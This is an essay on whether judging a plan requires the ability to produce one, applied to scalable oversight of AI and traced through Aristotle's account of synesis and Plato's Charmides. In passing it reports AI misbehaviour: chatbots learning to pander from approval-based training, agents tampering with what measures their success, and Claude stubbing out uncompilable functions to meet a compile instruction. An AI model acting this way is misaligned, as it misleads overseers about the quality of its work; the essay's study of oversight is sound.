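# Whether judging a plan requires the ability to produce one, in scalable oversight

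## What the question asks and why it arises in overseeing AI

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways a weaker overseer, either a person or another model, could reliably supervise a more capable AI system. The overseer has to accept or reject work that it could not have done itself. Whether it can do so soundly depends on how far judging a piece of work requires the ability to produce it, which is a question older than the field.

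A small example shows most of the difficulty. A van must carry vaccine from a depot to twelve villages and return, driving at most 400 km. It must get back before the cold boxes warm up, because it will still be carrying the unused doses. A planner submits a sheet that lists the villages in order, with the distance and driving time of each leg. A clerk has half an hour to approve it or send it back. The clerk can add and has a table of road distances, but could not have planned the route.

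A *plan* is a proposed course of action towards a goal, which somebody judges before anyone carries it out. The *producer* devises the plan and the *judge* evaluates it, and either can be a person or a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, so human staff may struggle to verify the oversight.

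Early definitions of scalable oversight focused on the scarcity of human oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues that defines the problem as making effective use of a limited amount of it. Later definitions added that the overseers may be less capable than the AI. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes supervising AI that may be better than its human overseers at most of the skills a task requires. The clerk has only half an hour, and may lack the skills to do much better with a free week.

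### Approval as a training signal

A clerk who wrongly approves one sheet spoils one delivery, but a wrong approval used to train a model can affect many later answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot over many rounds so that its answers score higher. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that a weaker system could improve a stronger one by judging it accurately. But the procedure cannot distinguish good reasons for approval from bad ones. If clerks approve neatly typed sheets more readily than scrawled ones, a planner trained on their approvals learns neat typing along with route planning. Ansh, in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, observes that supervised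 learning relies heavily on labellers who are more capable than the model, and that plain supervision gets worse as the model overtakes them.

The best-known learned error is flattery. Casper and colleagues note that training a chatbot to say things that users approve of can teach it to pander to their opinions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI's staff eventually traced this unintended habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The habit also spread to answers given without the Nerdy setting. A judge's blind spot about plans would be much harder to notice than a harmless word that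 anyone can count.

For some questions, it is a bad idea to replace judges by letting the van drive and scoring what happens. Jan Leike, in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of asking whether a long series of actions by an AI agent harmed a human. He would not want to find out by running the agent. A subtler reason to prefer approval in advance is that an agent that learns from outcomes can learn to manipulate them, for instance by tampering early on with whatever will later measure its success.

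Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that puts the judge's foresight in place of the observed outcome. At each step $i$, in situation $s_i$, training favours the action $a$ that maximises

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer may be human or artificial, but $r^A$ must not depend on what the action actually led to. The agent therefore loses its incentive to set up tricks that pay off several steps later. It keeps an incentive to make each single step look good to the overseer.

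With this method, rejecting a good plan also becomes a serious error. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a 37th move that looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who rewards only moves whose purpose he understands would have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their agents will not learn excellent strategies that the overseer cannot understand, just as they will not learn harmful ones of that kind. They did not recommend the method for the systems that existed when they wrote, whose potential for harm they considered limited. What an agent can learn from such training depends on how well the overseer recognises a good plan that he did not think of.

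### What the production requirement claims

The *production requirement* is the thesis that someone can judge a plan soundly only if they could devise a comparable one. A judgement is sound here if it depends on the plan's merits, so that the judge would approve a good plan and refuse a bad one without relying on luck or the planner's reputation. A comparable plan is any plan that does the job about as well, even by a different route.

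The thesis is only that the ability to produce a plan is necessary for judging one well. An excellent planner can therefore be a careless judge, but a judge who cannot plan and still judges well would count against the thesis.

Ansh sorts tasks into three groups: those people can do, those they can't do but whose results they can evaluate, and those they can neither do nor evaluate. If judging a plan requires the ability to produce one, the middle group is empty. Ansh thinks it isn't, and doubts that the three groups form a single scale of difficulty. Designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as hard as making very powerful AI safe, and people may be better at cryptography only because they have put more work into it. If so, people's ability to assess a plan depends partly on how much work has already been done in the field, and the plan's difficulty is a poor guide to whether they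 can assess it.

Experiments in this area often start with a judge who, without assistance, can neither perform the task reliably nor oversee a model's performance of it. Bowman and colleagues define their non-expert participants this way. The definition is sensible for testing whether assistance helps, but it leaves open whether being unable to perform a task makes someone unable to oversee it.

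### Four judging tasks

"Judging the route" can mean several jobs, and the clerk may be fit for some of them and hopeless at others.

A clerk may have to *rank two plans* for a van's route. If the better plan is the shorter one, the clerk only has to add up the distances in each. If it is the one less likely to strand the van in the rainy season, the clerk has to know the roads. In both cases, ranking the plans does not show that either is good enough.

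The clerk may instead have to *find a flaw*, such as a village the sheet leaves out or a route over a bridge that collapsed in March. One serious flaw is enough to send the sheet back, but finding none proves little, because the clerk may have searched poorly.

*Confirming that a plan meets a stated standard* takes a finite number of steps. The clerk ticks off the twelve villages, adds up the thirteen legs and compares the total with 400 km. He then adds up the driving and unloading times and compares that total with the number of hours the boxes stay cold. His verdict is only as accurate as the distance table, and it covers only what the standard mentions.

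The last job is *certifying that no better plan or hidden harm exists*. Suppose a nurse rides this van to a thirteenth village every Tuesday, but nobody wrote this down. The new route passes every check but leaves that village without its clinic. To certify the sheet, the clerk would have to rule out harms that no one has listed.

The difference remains even if only length matters. Let $L(r)$ be the length of route $r$. Confirming means checking that $L(r) \le 400$, and ranking means checking whether $L(r) < L(r')$ for a second route $r'$. Certifying that no shorter route exists means establishing that $L(s) \ge L(r)$ for every possible route $s$, and twelve villages can be visited in 479,001,600 orders.

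### Three senses of being able to produce

"Able to produce" is just as imprecise. In the most demanding sense, it means devising a comparable plan unaided in the time available, which the clerk cannot do in half an hour.

Being able to produce a plan can also mean being able to find one given unlimited search. In this sense the clerk can plan routes, because he could write out every possible order of the stops. At one per second, this would take him about fifteen years.

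In a still weaker sense, being able to produce a plan means being able to follow the reasoning once somebody explains it. The planner explains that three of the villages lie across a river with a single bridge, so the van should serve them in one trip. The clerk sees the point at once, though he would never have thought of it himself. This is closer to understanding than to producing, but it is often all that people are asking for when they demand that a judge be "up to" the work.

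The production requirement can be true for one pairing of task and sense and false for another. For confirmation, it fails in the first sense, because the clerk can add thirteen distances although he could not have found the order in half an hour. It also fails if the ability required is following the reasoning, because he gets the same sum whether or not he sees why the river villages belong together. If he is allowed unlimited search, the requirement holds trivially, because anyone who can check a route can, given enough time, list all the routes and check each one until one passes. The same is true of other plans, at least where someone can list the candidates and one of them is good enough.

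The answer is different if the clerk must certify, alone and within the half hour, that no shorter route exists. If he did this by working through the alternatives, he would find the best route, so he could have produced it in the time available. Judging the plan then requires the ability to produce one, even in the most demanding sense, unless someone gives him a shorter argument that no better route exists.

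For hidden harm, the answer depends on whether the judge must find a particular flaw or rule out every harm. The nurse cannot plan routes, but she would spot the missing clinic immediately, so finding that flaw does not require the ability to produce a plan. Ruling out every hidden harm does seem to require following the planner's reasoning, because a judge who cannot say why the van waits forty minutes at the sixth village cannot rule out that the wait is a problem. Following the reasoning is still not sufficient, since the planner may never have thought about the nurse either.

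### A million lines of code, approved in May 2026

On 14 May 2026 Jarred Sumner approved AI work that he could not have done himself in the time available. Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, and had written it in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Anthropic's model Claude, up to about 64 at a time, translated it into another language, Rust, in eleven days. The change added just over a million lines. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do it by hand. He is not a neutral source, because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a Claude model that was not yet public.

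Sumner based his approval mainly on a stated standard, merging the new code once every test passed on all platforms and he had made sure the tests were really running. Bun's tests do not depend on the language Bun is written in, and they make 1,386,826 separate checks on one platform alone. He left much of the search for flaws to additional copies of Claude, which saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. He checked that these reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and read a good deal of the old and new code side by side.

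Nobody had certified that the rewrite was free of hidden harm, and it did cause some. The July post reports 19 known regressions, features that had worked before and then broke, all since fixed. It also reports that the new version fixes 128 old bugs. Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line that ran in every Zig build was left out of the finished Rust builds, which removed a step the development server needed. The million or so checks had not caught this. Sumner seems to have understood the limits of his evidence, since he was confident enough to commit to the rewrite but not yet to release it.

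A producer can satisfy a standard and still miss its purpose. In an earlier episode, Claude was asked to get all the parts of the program to compile, and it replaced the functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins, which the instruction had not ruled out.

This is a favourable case for the production requirement. Sumner could not have produced the port in eleven days, but he had written the first version of Bun himself in a year, and he says that anyone who understands the Zig code understands the translated Rust. So he could follow the work, and with enough time he could probably have done it. Many people who now commission software can do neither. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) deals with "vibe coding", in which users describe what they want in ordinary language and a model builds it. These users can't fully specify the result or fully verify it.

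Even an expert's approval is becoming a weaker sign that the expert understands the work. Bodkin and colleagues write that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They expect the volume of work to overwhelm human overseers long before the work exceeds what experts can understand. They also cite Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work. The definition of "leads" has a human supervise, correct and approve the work, but doesn't require that person to understand it.

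Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless. That claim is too strong for a clerk adding up thirteen distances, but much more plausible for someone who has to vouch that a million lines of code contain nothing harmful. They propose an oral examination in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent auditors without AI help. If they cannot, work on it stops. The auditors would not ask whether these people could have written the code themselves, or ask them to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands.

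## Aristotle on understanding as judging another person's deliberation

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle tried to describe the ability a person uses when he explains work he could not have produced. Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics* covers the kinds of thinking that go into living and acting well. The most important of them for action is *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, which prescribes what to do. Chapters 9 to 11 compare it with good deliberation (*euboulia*), a sense of what is fair (*gnome*), and *synesis*, the capacity to judge well what another person says about practical matters. W. D. Ross translates *synesis* as "understanding". An online edition that follows Ross closely has "discernment" in *Section 10*, and some scholars prefer "comprehension".

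If people have a capacity for judging another person's deliberation, and it differs from practical wisdom, then they have a way of judging plans that isn't also a way of making them. That would seem to count against the claim that judging a plan requires the ability to produce one. How much it counts depends on exactly what distinction Aristotle draws.

### What makes deliberation good

For Aristotle, deliberation is inquiry into what to do. People deliberate only about things that could be otherwise and that they have the power to do. In VI.9 he argues by elimination that good deliberation is a correctness in the thinking itself, before it reaches a conclusion. It isn't scientific knowledge, because people don't inquire into what they already know. It isn't skill at guessing, because a good guess comes quickly and without reasoning, whereas people deliberate for a long time. And it isn't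 opinion, because a person who holds an opinion has already arrived at an assertion, while a person who is deliberating is still searching and calculating.

Thinking can be correct in one respect and not in another, so Aristotle adds conditions for good deliberation. The end must be good, because a clever but bad man may calculate his way to exactly what he wanted and so get himself a great evil. The means must also be right, and the reasoning must not rely on a false premise. Suppose the vaccine planner puts the three river villages into one trip because he wrongly thinks there is a toll on the bridge. The grouping is still sensible, because the bridge is a long way from the other villages, but he reached it by luck, and Aristotle would not call this good deliberation. Time also matters, so a planner who takes a month to find the route a colleague finds in a morning has not yet deliberated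 well.

Aristotle also separates deliberating well towards a particular end from deliberating well without qualification, where the end is a good human life. A route that keeps the doses cold and stays under 400 km serves the particular end, but it may still fail to serve a good human life if it leaves the thirteenth village without its weekly clinic.

These conditions make judging someone's deliberation harder than judging the plan that came out of it. The sheet the clerk sees shows distances and times, but not the imaginary toll. If he approves it, he approves a good plan based on bad reasoning, and no harm follows this week. But the mistake matters if he means to trust the planner's next sheet because of this one. To catch it, he would have to hear the planner explain why the river villages belong together, and judge that explanation.

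### A capacity that only judges

Aristotle discusses this situation in VI.10. He says synesis deals only with matters that might puzzle someone and lead him to deliberate, which are the same matters phronesis deals with. It does not deal with eternal and unchanging things, or with everything that comes into being. He also distinguishes it from opinion, since otherwise everyone would have it, and from special sciences such as medicine, the science of health.

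Phronesis issues commands, because its end is what one ought or ought not to do, while synesis "only judges". *ΣΥΝΕΣΙΣ*, a 2022 paper on what *synesis* meant in classical Greek, points out that Plato had already divided the discerning from the prescriptive in his *Statesman*.

Aristotle then says that synesis is neither having phronesis nor acquiring it, and he explains the name by a comparison with learning. Greek speakers said that a learner "understands" when he exercises knowledge. Similarly, a person shows synesis when he uses opinion to judge soundly what somebody else says about practical matters.

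Aristotle uses "opinion" to mean thought about things that could be otherwise. He does not intend it dismissively, and in VI.5 he makes phronesis itself a virtue of the part of the soul that forms opinions. Someone judging a practical proposal relies on his beliefs, such as that the lower road floods in April or that this driver always underestimates how long unloading takes, because he has no theorems to work from.

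### From "different" to "separable"

An argument against the production requirement can start from VI.10 and run as follows:

1. Synesis and phronesis deal with the same matters, the ones people deliberate about.
2. Phronesis prescribes what to do about them, whereas synesis only judges, soundly, what another person says about them.
3. So synesis and phronesis are different capacities.
4. Phronesis is the capacity that produces good plans.
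5. If two capacities are different, a person can have one without the other.
6. So a person can judge plans soundly without being able to produce good ones.

Aristotle asserts the first three of these. He comes close to the fourth, but he never states the fifth or draws the conclusion.

One can object that VI.10 contrasts judging with *commanding*, and a command is not a plan. Devising plans belongs to good deliberation, which Aristotle treats separately in VI.9. The contrast in VI.10 would then fit a judge who is fully able to deliberate but gives no orders. Suppose the depot hires a retired route planner as its clerk. He "only judges", since he commands nobody, but his judgement may be good because he could have planned the route himself.

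Aristotle counts devising as the work of phronesis. In VI.7 he says that deliberating well is above all the work of the practically wise, and he repeats the connection at the end of VI.9. But this doesn't yet show that synesis excludes devising.

Read together, the two chapters do contrast judging with devising, at least as activities. In VI.9 Aristotle associates deliberation with searching and opinion with having reached an assertion. In VI.10 he says that synesis uses opinion to judge what somebody else has said. So the judge begins where the producer's search has stopped. He can also judge matters on which he could not deliberate, since nobody deliberates about what he has no power to do. A clerk without a van cannot deliberate about where to drive one, but he can judge what the driver proposes. Simon (2017), in *Sunesis as Ethical Discernment in Aristotle*, likewise argues that synesis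 has no direct part in practical deliberation. The contrast does not settle which abilities judging draws on. The retired planner isn't searching for a route when he reads the sheet, but he may still be relying on the skill he acquired by searching.

The step from "different" to "separable" has a more serious problem, because Aristotle gives counterexamples to it. He says in VI.12 that practical wisdom is not the same as cleverness, the ability to hit whatever target one has set, but does not exist without it. In VI.13 he says that practical wisdom and moral virtue are distinct, but that nobody can have one without the other. Synesis could likewise be distinct from practical wisdom but impossible to have without it, in which case judging a plan would still require the ability to produce one.

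Two points in VI.10 count slightly against this. Aristotle denies that synesis is even the *acquiring* of phronesis, which suggests that he doesn't regard a good judge of advice as someone still learning to give it. He also derives the name "synesis" from learning. A student can follow a geometry proof that he would never have discovered, and if the comparison holds throughout, a judge could assess advice that he would never have thought of. But Aristotle offers the comparison to explain a word, and the learner he describes is already exercising knowledge, so it is weak evidence about which abilities a judge can do without.

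The argument needs a person who has synesis but lacks phronesis, and Kontos proposes one in *Fully Virtuous Spectators without Practical Wisdom*. He reads synesis as the capacity of a spectator, who judges practical matters correctly but whose judgements are not commands and do not motivate action. On this account, the self-controlled person is a fully virtuous judge but not a fully virtuous agent. In Aristotle's ethics, such a person has bad appetites but acts rightly in spite of them, and so falls short of moral virtue. Since Aristotle thinks phronesis requires moral virtue, the self-controlled person lacks phronesis too.

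If Kontos is right, someone can judge another person's deliberation soundly without being practically wise. This is little help against the claim that judging a plan requires the ability to produce one, because it doesn't show that a sound judge can be bad at planning. Kontos's self-controlled spectator lacks well-ordered desire, but nothing prevents him from working out an excellent plan. Aristotle allows in VI.9 that even the man who gives in to his appetites can calculate how to reach the end he sets himself.

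### The same people seem to have both

The text also contains evidence for the opposite view. In VI.11 Aristotle remarks that all these capacities converge, and that we credit the same people with understanding, judgement and practical wisdom. In the online edition's wording (*Section 11*), people count as having judgement when they exercise prudence (its word for phronesis) and discernment. On either version, anyone looking for a good judge of plans would end up choosing a good planner.

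Aristotle is reporting how people give praise, though, and his explanation does not make one capacity depend on another. He says that all of these capacities deal with particulars, and that people learn to see particulars correctly through experience. A dispatcher with twenty years at the depot may both plan good routes and spot bad ones. Both abilities could come from that experience rather than from each other. Someone could then have only the ability to judge, but such a person might be hard to find.

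Engberg-Pedersen (1979), in *Converging Aristotelian faculties*, suggests that good deliberation, synesis and gnome may converge because they are distinguishable parts of the whole state of knowledge that is practical wisdom, but finds that Aristotle leaves the exact differences "somewhat in the dark". This suggestion distinguishes judging from deliberating, which helps the argument from VI.10, but it doesn't establish that a person can have one without the other. Some parts of a whole can exist alone, as when people learn to read music without learning to compose it, but others can't.

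*Magna Moralia*, a shorter treatise on ethics handed down with Aristotle's works and possibly not by him, gives less support to the idea that someone can judge a plan without being able to produce one. It says in I.34 that people are called *synetos*, meaning that they have synesis, "because of their being able to deliberate" (in the translation that *ΣΥΝΕΣΙΣ* gives), in that they judge something and see correctly. It also calls synesis a part of phronesis, and holds that one could not separate the person who has the one from the person who has the other.

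If this is Aristotle's own view, it rules out a judge who cannot deliberate at all, and the claim of inseparability counts directly against separating synesis from phronesis. Still, someone can be able to deliberate without being able to devise a *comparable* plan. The clerk deliberates competently about his own affairs and could route a van to three villages, but he is no match for the planner. The sentence about the *synetos* also seems to explain "able to deliberate" as judging and seeing correctly, and if so it requires no further skill in devising plans. The author does not discuss how good a deliberator the judge has to be compared with the person he is judging.

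So VI.10 doesn't refute the production requirement. If being able to produce a plan only means being able to follow the reasoning once somebody explains it, Aristotle would agree that a judge needs this ability, since synesis consists largely in using it. These chapters leave open whether the judge must also be able to devise a comparable plan unaided. But they describe sound judging in some detail and never list skill in devising plans as part of it, which is some reason to doubt that it is.

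### What the judge is judging

How much a judge needs also depends on what he is trying to find out about the proposal, and scholars disagree about what that is. The most widely held view, which *ΣΥΝΕΣΙΣ* attributes to J. A. Stewart (1892), René-Antoine Gauthier and Jean-Yves Jolif (1958), C. D. C. Reeve (2013) and several others, is that synesis assesses whether a choice or action is morally right. Gauthier and Jolif even translate it as "conscience". Such a judge must know what people ought to aim at and what they owe one another, but need not be good at finding means. Even if he had no idea how to draw up a better route, the clerk would see that nobody should take away a village's clinic to save forty kilometres.

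The main difficulty for this view, according to *ΣΥΝΕΣΙΣ*, is that it leaves gnome without a distinct role. Aristotle defines gnome in VI.11 as correct judgement of what is equitable, and his word for "equitable" often just means "good". If gnome already judges what is good, a second capacity for moral assessment is superfluous. Reeve answers that gnome covers only cases in which the letter of the law falls short of justice. Stewart answers that synesis concerns future action, as when citizens in an assembly weigh a fellow citizen's proposal, while gnome concerns past action, as when jurors weigh what a defendant did. *ΣΥΝΕΣΙΣ* finds Reeve's distinction artificial and finds hardly any support for Stewart's, since Aristotle mentions neither jurors nor law courts here.

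This is unfortunate, because Stewart's assembly is the closest example in these discussions to a layman approving an expert's plan. But the moral reading does not depend on either answer. Engberg-Pedersen takes equitable acts to be good acts insofar as they involve other people, which fits Aristotle's remark that equity is common to all good people in their dealings with others. Gnome could then be the narrower capacity, and synesis would still apply to the rest of practical life.

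Simon, whom *ΣΥΝΕΣΙΣ* also places in the moral camp, is more specific about when people use synesis. He argues that they use it when they have no immediate decision of their own to deliberate about, for example when they criticise a past action or advise someone else. Aristotle says in VI.2 that nobody deliberates about the past, so when a critic judges last month's delivery, deliberation about it is over for everyone. The critic also knows that the van got stuck, while an adviser has to judge without knowing the outcome. If the driver asks "Should I take the lower road?", the adviser can answer well by knowing that it floods. But if the driver then asks "Then how should I go?", answering well requires planning. Advice can therefore easily turn from judging a plan into producing one, and an account of synesis that includes both advice and criticism will sometimes require the judge to be able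 to plan.

On the third reading, the judge has to work out what a speaker means or is up to. The evidence for this in *ΣΥΝΕΣΙΣ* comes mostly from outside Aristotle, in cases where someone infers, or fails to infer, something hidden from what is plain. In Herodotus, the oracle at Delphi tells the Thebans to seek help from "the ones closest". Their neighbours already help them, so they are baffled until one man in the assembly understands that the oracle means Aegina, the sister of Thebes in legend. Also in Herodotus, Arion grasps that the crew of his ship intend to take his money and throw him overboard. In Aeschylus's *Persians*, Xerxes fails to see through the Greek who urges him to send his ships into the straits of Salamis. A Hippocratic author credits doctors with synesis because they infer a hidden disease from signs such as the patient's breathing.

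*ΣΥΝΕΣΙΣ* applies this to VI.10 with an example. Someone proposes that we apologise to a person we have wronged. Before asking whether this would be right, a judge can consider whether the proposer wants to keep the peace or bears us a grudge, whether "apologise" means a few words or a gift, and whether the wronged person would be less resentful afterwards. A judge who gets these right has understood the proposal without yet assessing it morally.

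Of the three accounts, this one covers hidden harm most fully, at least where a planner has hidden it on purpose. It also implies that detecting such harm depends fairly little on planning ability. Arion could see that the sailors were about to rob him without knowing how to rob a passenger at sea. If the vaccine planner has added a forty-minute stop so that his cousin can sell some of the doses, the clerk may work this out from the cousin's address and the planner's evasive answers. Skill in routing would help the clerk only if it let him see that no honest route needed the stop.

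But this reading is open to doubt as an interpretation of Aristotle, and it has a more serious weakness as a defence of unskilled judges. *ΣΥΝΕΣΙΣ* concedes that Aristotle uses the word far more narrowly than any other classical author, so its meaning in Herodotus is limited evidence for its meaning in VI.10. Aristotle speaks there of judging soundly about what to do, which seems to mean giving a verdict on the advice. *ΣΥΝΕΣΙΣ* allows that synesis can lead a citizen to such a verdict, for instance that a decree will not advance the city's interests. But it suggests that, in Aristotle's scheme, weighing a proposal against one's ends belongs to good deliberation and not to synesis. If so, a person with synesis alone can say what a plan amounts to and what its author is after. To say whether anyone should adopt it, he needs the capacity for devising plans, which Aristotle described in VI.9.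 On this reading, the production requirement is wrong about understanding a plan but may well be right about approving one.

### Experience, good ends and a shared life

All three readings assume an experienced judge. In VI.8 Aristotle says that young people become good mathematicians but not practically wise, because practical wisdom needs familiarity with particulars, which takes time to acquire. In VI.7 he says that a man who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, is less likely to produce health than one who just knows that chicken is wholesome. Adding up thirteen distances is closer to mathematics, and a bright twelve-year-old could do it. Synesis is for the parts of the clerk's job that arithmetic can't settle, such as whether the lower road will be passable in April. So Aristotle's account is little help with checking whether a plan meets a stated numerical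 standard, which is where it is easiest to argue that a judge need not be able to produce a plan. It applies to the harder cases, in which the clerk needs at least the familiarity with the road that comes from living near it.

Aristotle advises people who lack experience to defer to those who have it. In VI.11 he says that people should attend to the undemonstrated sayings of the old, the experienced and the practically wise no less than to demonstrations, because experience has given them an eye for what is right. This is often good advice, but a clerk who accepts a route because Marta drew it up is judging Marta rather than the route. He trusts her because many of her earlier routes succeeded, and he would have no such basis for accepting a route from a planner who arrived yesterday.

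The judge must also want the right things. Practical reasoning starts from a premise about what is best, and Aristotle says in VI.12 that only the good person sees this premise, because wickedness deceives people about the starting points of action. He says this of phronesis, but it should hold for synesis too, at least if the judge evaluates the plan's end as well as its means. A clerk who cares only about the fuel bill will approve the route that abandons the clinic, even if he could plan routes well himself, while an honest clerk who plans badly may reject it. Aristotle replaces the requirement that a judge be able to produce plans with a requirement on character, which is just as hard to meet. The judge's character matters less when someone trustworthy has already set the end and the judge only has to confirm that the plan reaches it.

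Kontos draws on Aristotle's *Rhetoric* to argue that feelings influence a spectator's judgements even though those judgements do not move him to act. So even a clerk with nothing to gain from the delivery may approve the sheet because he likes the planner.

The speaker in VI.10 is not far ahead of the person who judges him. The practically wise in Book VI are men like Pericles, who see what is good for themselves and for people in general. They deliberate better than most of their fellow citizens, but about the same city, and in terms that an attentive listener can follow. In VI.7 Aristotle mentions things greater than human beings, such as the heavenly bodies, but only as objects of philosophical study, not as advisers. Philosophers such as Thales and Anaxagoras know remarkable and difficult things, he says, but they have philosophic wisdom without practical wisdom, and do not know what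 is to their own advantage. Nothing in these chapters of Book VI describes a deliberator so far ahead of the judge that the judge cannot understand the reasons for the plan. A judge exercises understanding (*synesis*) on what someone else says, so he cannot use it if he cannot follow what the planner says. The only guidance Aristotle offers him is to trust people with experience, which presupposes that he can tell who they are. Aristotle discusses laymen who judge makers' work elsewhere, in the *Politics* and in *Nicomachean Ethics* X.9.

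## Users, laymen and rival experts as judges of work they cannot do

Aristotle, in *Politics* III.11, asks how much power a city should give to free men who have neither wealth nor special merit. One objection to giving them much applies the production requirement to medicine and then to politics. It holds that only someone who could cure a patient can judge whether a doctor has cured him properly. If the same is true of every art, only people who understand government should elect magistrates or call them to account.

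Aristotle answers partly by pointing to educated men who have studied an art without practising it. People credit them with judgement, he says, as readily as they credit the professionals. His better-known answer is that some makers are not the only or the best judges of what they make. The householder judges a house better than the builder, the pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook. If he is right, judging the products of these arts does not require the ability to make them. Users even have an advantage over makers because they experience the faults, although makers may know what causes them.

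Aristotle also argues that many ordinary people may judge better together than a few excellent ones, just as a feast to which many contribute can be better than a dinner that one person pays for. Each person at a play understands some part of it, and together they understand the whole. The argument fits the vaccine route well, where each of the twelve village nurses knows one village and nobody at the depot knows all twelve. Aristotle doubts that the argument holds for every crowd, since the same reasoning would apply to a herd of animals.

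Risse (2001), in *The Virtuous Group*, complains that some modern accounts of this passage don't explain where the assembly's practical wisdom comes from. Hatzistavrou (2021), in *Aristotle on the Authority of the Many*, suggests that it comes from experience. On his reading, the members of the group understand politics less well than the best citizens do, but have more experience between them. They reach good decisions on particular policies by adding up their separate judgements, without discussing the reasons. If so, a group can be right about a plan that none of its members could defend, but only if they have relevant experience, since without it many people judge no better than one.

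### Telling a doctor from a quack

Later in the *Politics*, when discussing whether children should learn to play music, Aristotle says that it is "difficult, if not impossible" for people who do not perform to judge performances well, though he mentions that the Spartans were said to judge melodies correctly without learning music. His view here seems to conflict with III.11, where he says the many judge music better than any single man. Perhaps he assumes that the citizens in the audience all learned to play as boys.

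However, Aristotle requires only some practice in the art, not the ability to give a comparable performance. Future judges should start young and stop well short of the feats that professionals perform in contests, and they may give up playing when they are older. A clerk who once planned a few short routes would meet this standard, though he could never have planned this one. Aristotle also worries that a vulgar audience lowers the quality of the music because the musicians play to please it. People now have the same worry about training a chatbot on its users' approval.

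At the end of Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that choosing good laws takes as much intelligence as any other part of lawmaking. He is answering the sophists, who taught politics for a fee and thought it easy to legislate by collecting well-regarded laws and picking the best. He says that experienced people judge the works of their field rightly and understand how they were achieved. Inexperienced people must be content if they can see whether a work is "well or ill made" (W. D. Ross's translation), as with a painting. Similarly, he considers medical textbooks useful only to experienced readers.

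Aristotle leaves some room for lay judges here. He asks for experience, which a person might gain without being able to make the thing, and he allows that even the inexperienced may manage a rough verdict. But a clerk who must decide whether this particular route will work in April needs more than a rough verdict.

Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927) contains a more radical argument. Critias has defined temperance as a "science of science", a knowledge of what one knows and does not know. Socrates asks whether a man who had only this knowledge could tell a real doctor from an impostor. Because medicine is about health and disease, he would have to check whether the doctor's statements about them are true and his treatments right, and nobody could do either without knowing medicine. Socrates concludes that only a doctor can test a doctor, and that craftsmen in general can recognise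 only their own kind.

The commentary *The Argument from Benefit (169c3–175a8)* points out a possible joke. At the start of the dialogue, Critias tricks the young Charmides by telling him that Socrates is a doctor. If the argument is sound, Critias could not have known that this was false.

Socrates uses the argument to attack a definition and ends the discussion in doubt, so Plato may not have believed its conclusion about medicine. The argument's weakest step is the claim that nobody without medical knowledge can tell whether a treatment was right. After treatment, a family can see that the fever has gone, and a town can see that one doctor's patients recover more often than another's. The argument is much harder to answer before treatment, when the doctor proposes to bleed the patient and the family has only his word that it will help.

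### Judging a dish before anyone cooks it

A user's advantage over the maker comes from contact with the finished product, which doesn't exist yet when someone has to approve a plan. The guest judges a dish he can taste, and the householder has spent several winters in the house. The clerk is more like a guest who has been handed a recipe. To judge it, he must predict how the dish will taste, which is a large part of what a cook knows how to do.

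Aristotle's examples of users therefore best support lay judgement made after the fact. He notes that Solon, the Athenian lawgiver, let the people elect magistrates and call them to account, but not hold office singly. The citizens who call a magistrate to account have lived under his decisions. Aristotle also wants citizens to share in deliberation about future action. The examples of the guest and the householder give little support for this, so he has to rely on the argument that many people together have more experience.

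The pilot is an intermediate case. He can look at a new rudder on the quay and guess how it will steer, as long as it resembles the many others he has steered with. If the carpenter proposes a kind of steering gear that nobody has used, the pilot still knows what he wants from it, but he can predict little better than a passenger whether he will get it.

How much a user's knowledge helps with a plan also depends on what he has to do with it:

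- When he ranks two plans, he knows which result he would prefer, but he needs somebody to tell him what each plan will lead to. If one route brings the van to a village on Monday and the other on Thursday, the villagers can say at once which is better, because they know that everyone is at market on Thursday. They cannot say which route is likelier to keep to its timetable.
- When he looks for flaws, he is good at noticing that a plan does not fit the life around it. A householder studying the builder's drawings will see that the kitchen is too far from the well, but not that a beam is too thin.
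- When he confirms that a plan meets a stated standard, his knowledge of use may add nothing to the arithmetic. He is more useful earlier, when somebody has to decide what the standard should be.
- When he must certify that there is no better plan or hidden harm, being a user is not enough even after the event. A guest who enjoyed his dinner does not know whether the cook could have made a better one, and a slow poison may taste of nothing.

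A judge can sometimes avoid the problem by having part of the plan tested on a small scale. The driver could take the route once with empty cold boxes, which would use a day's fuel, and the villagers could then complain about what actually happened. This doesn't help if people can carry out the plan only once, or if its harm takes years to appear.

### A novice between two experts

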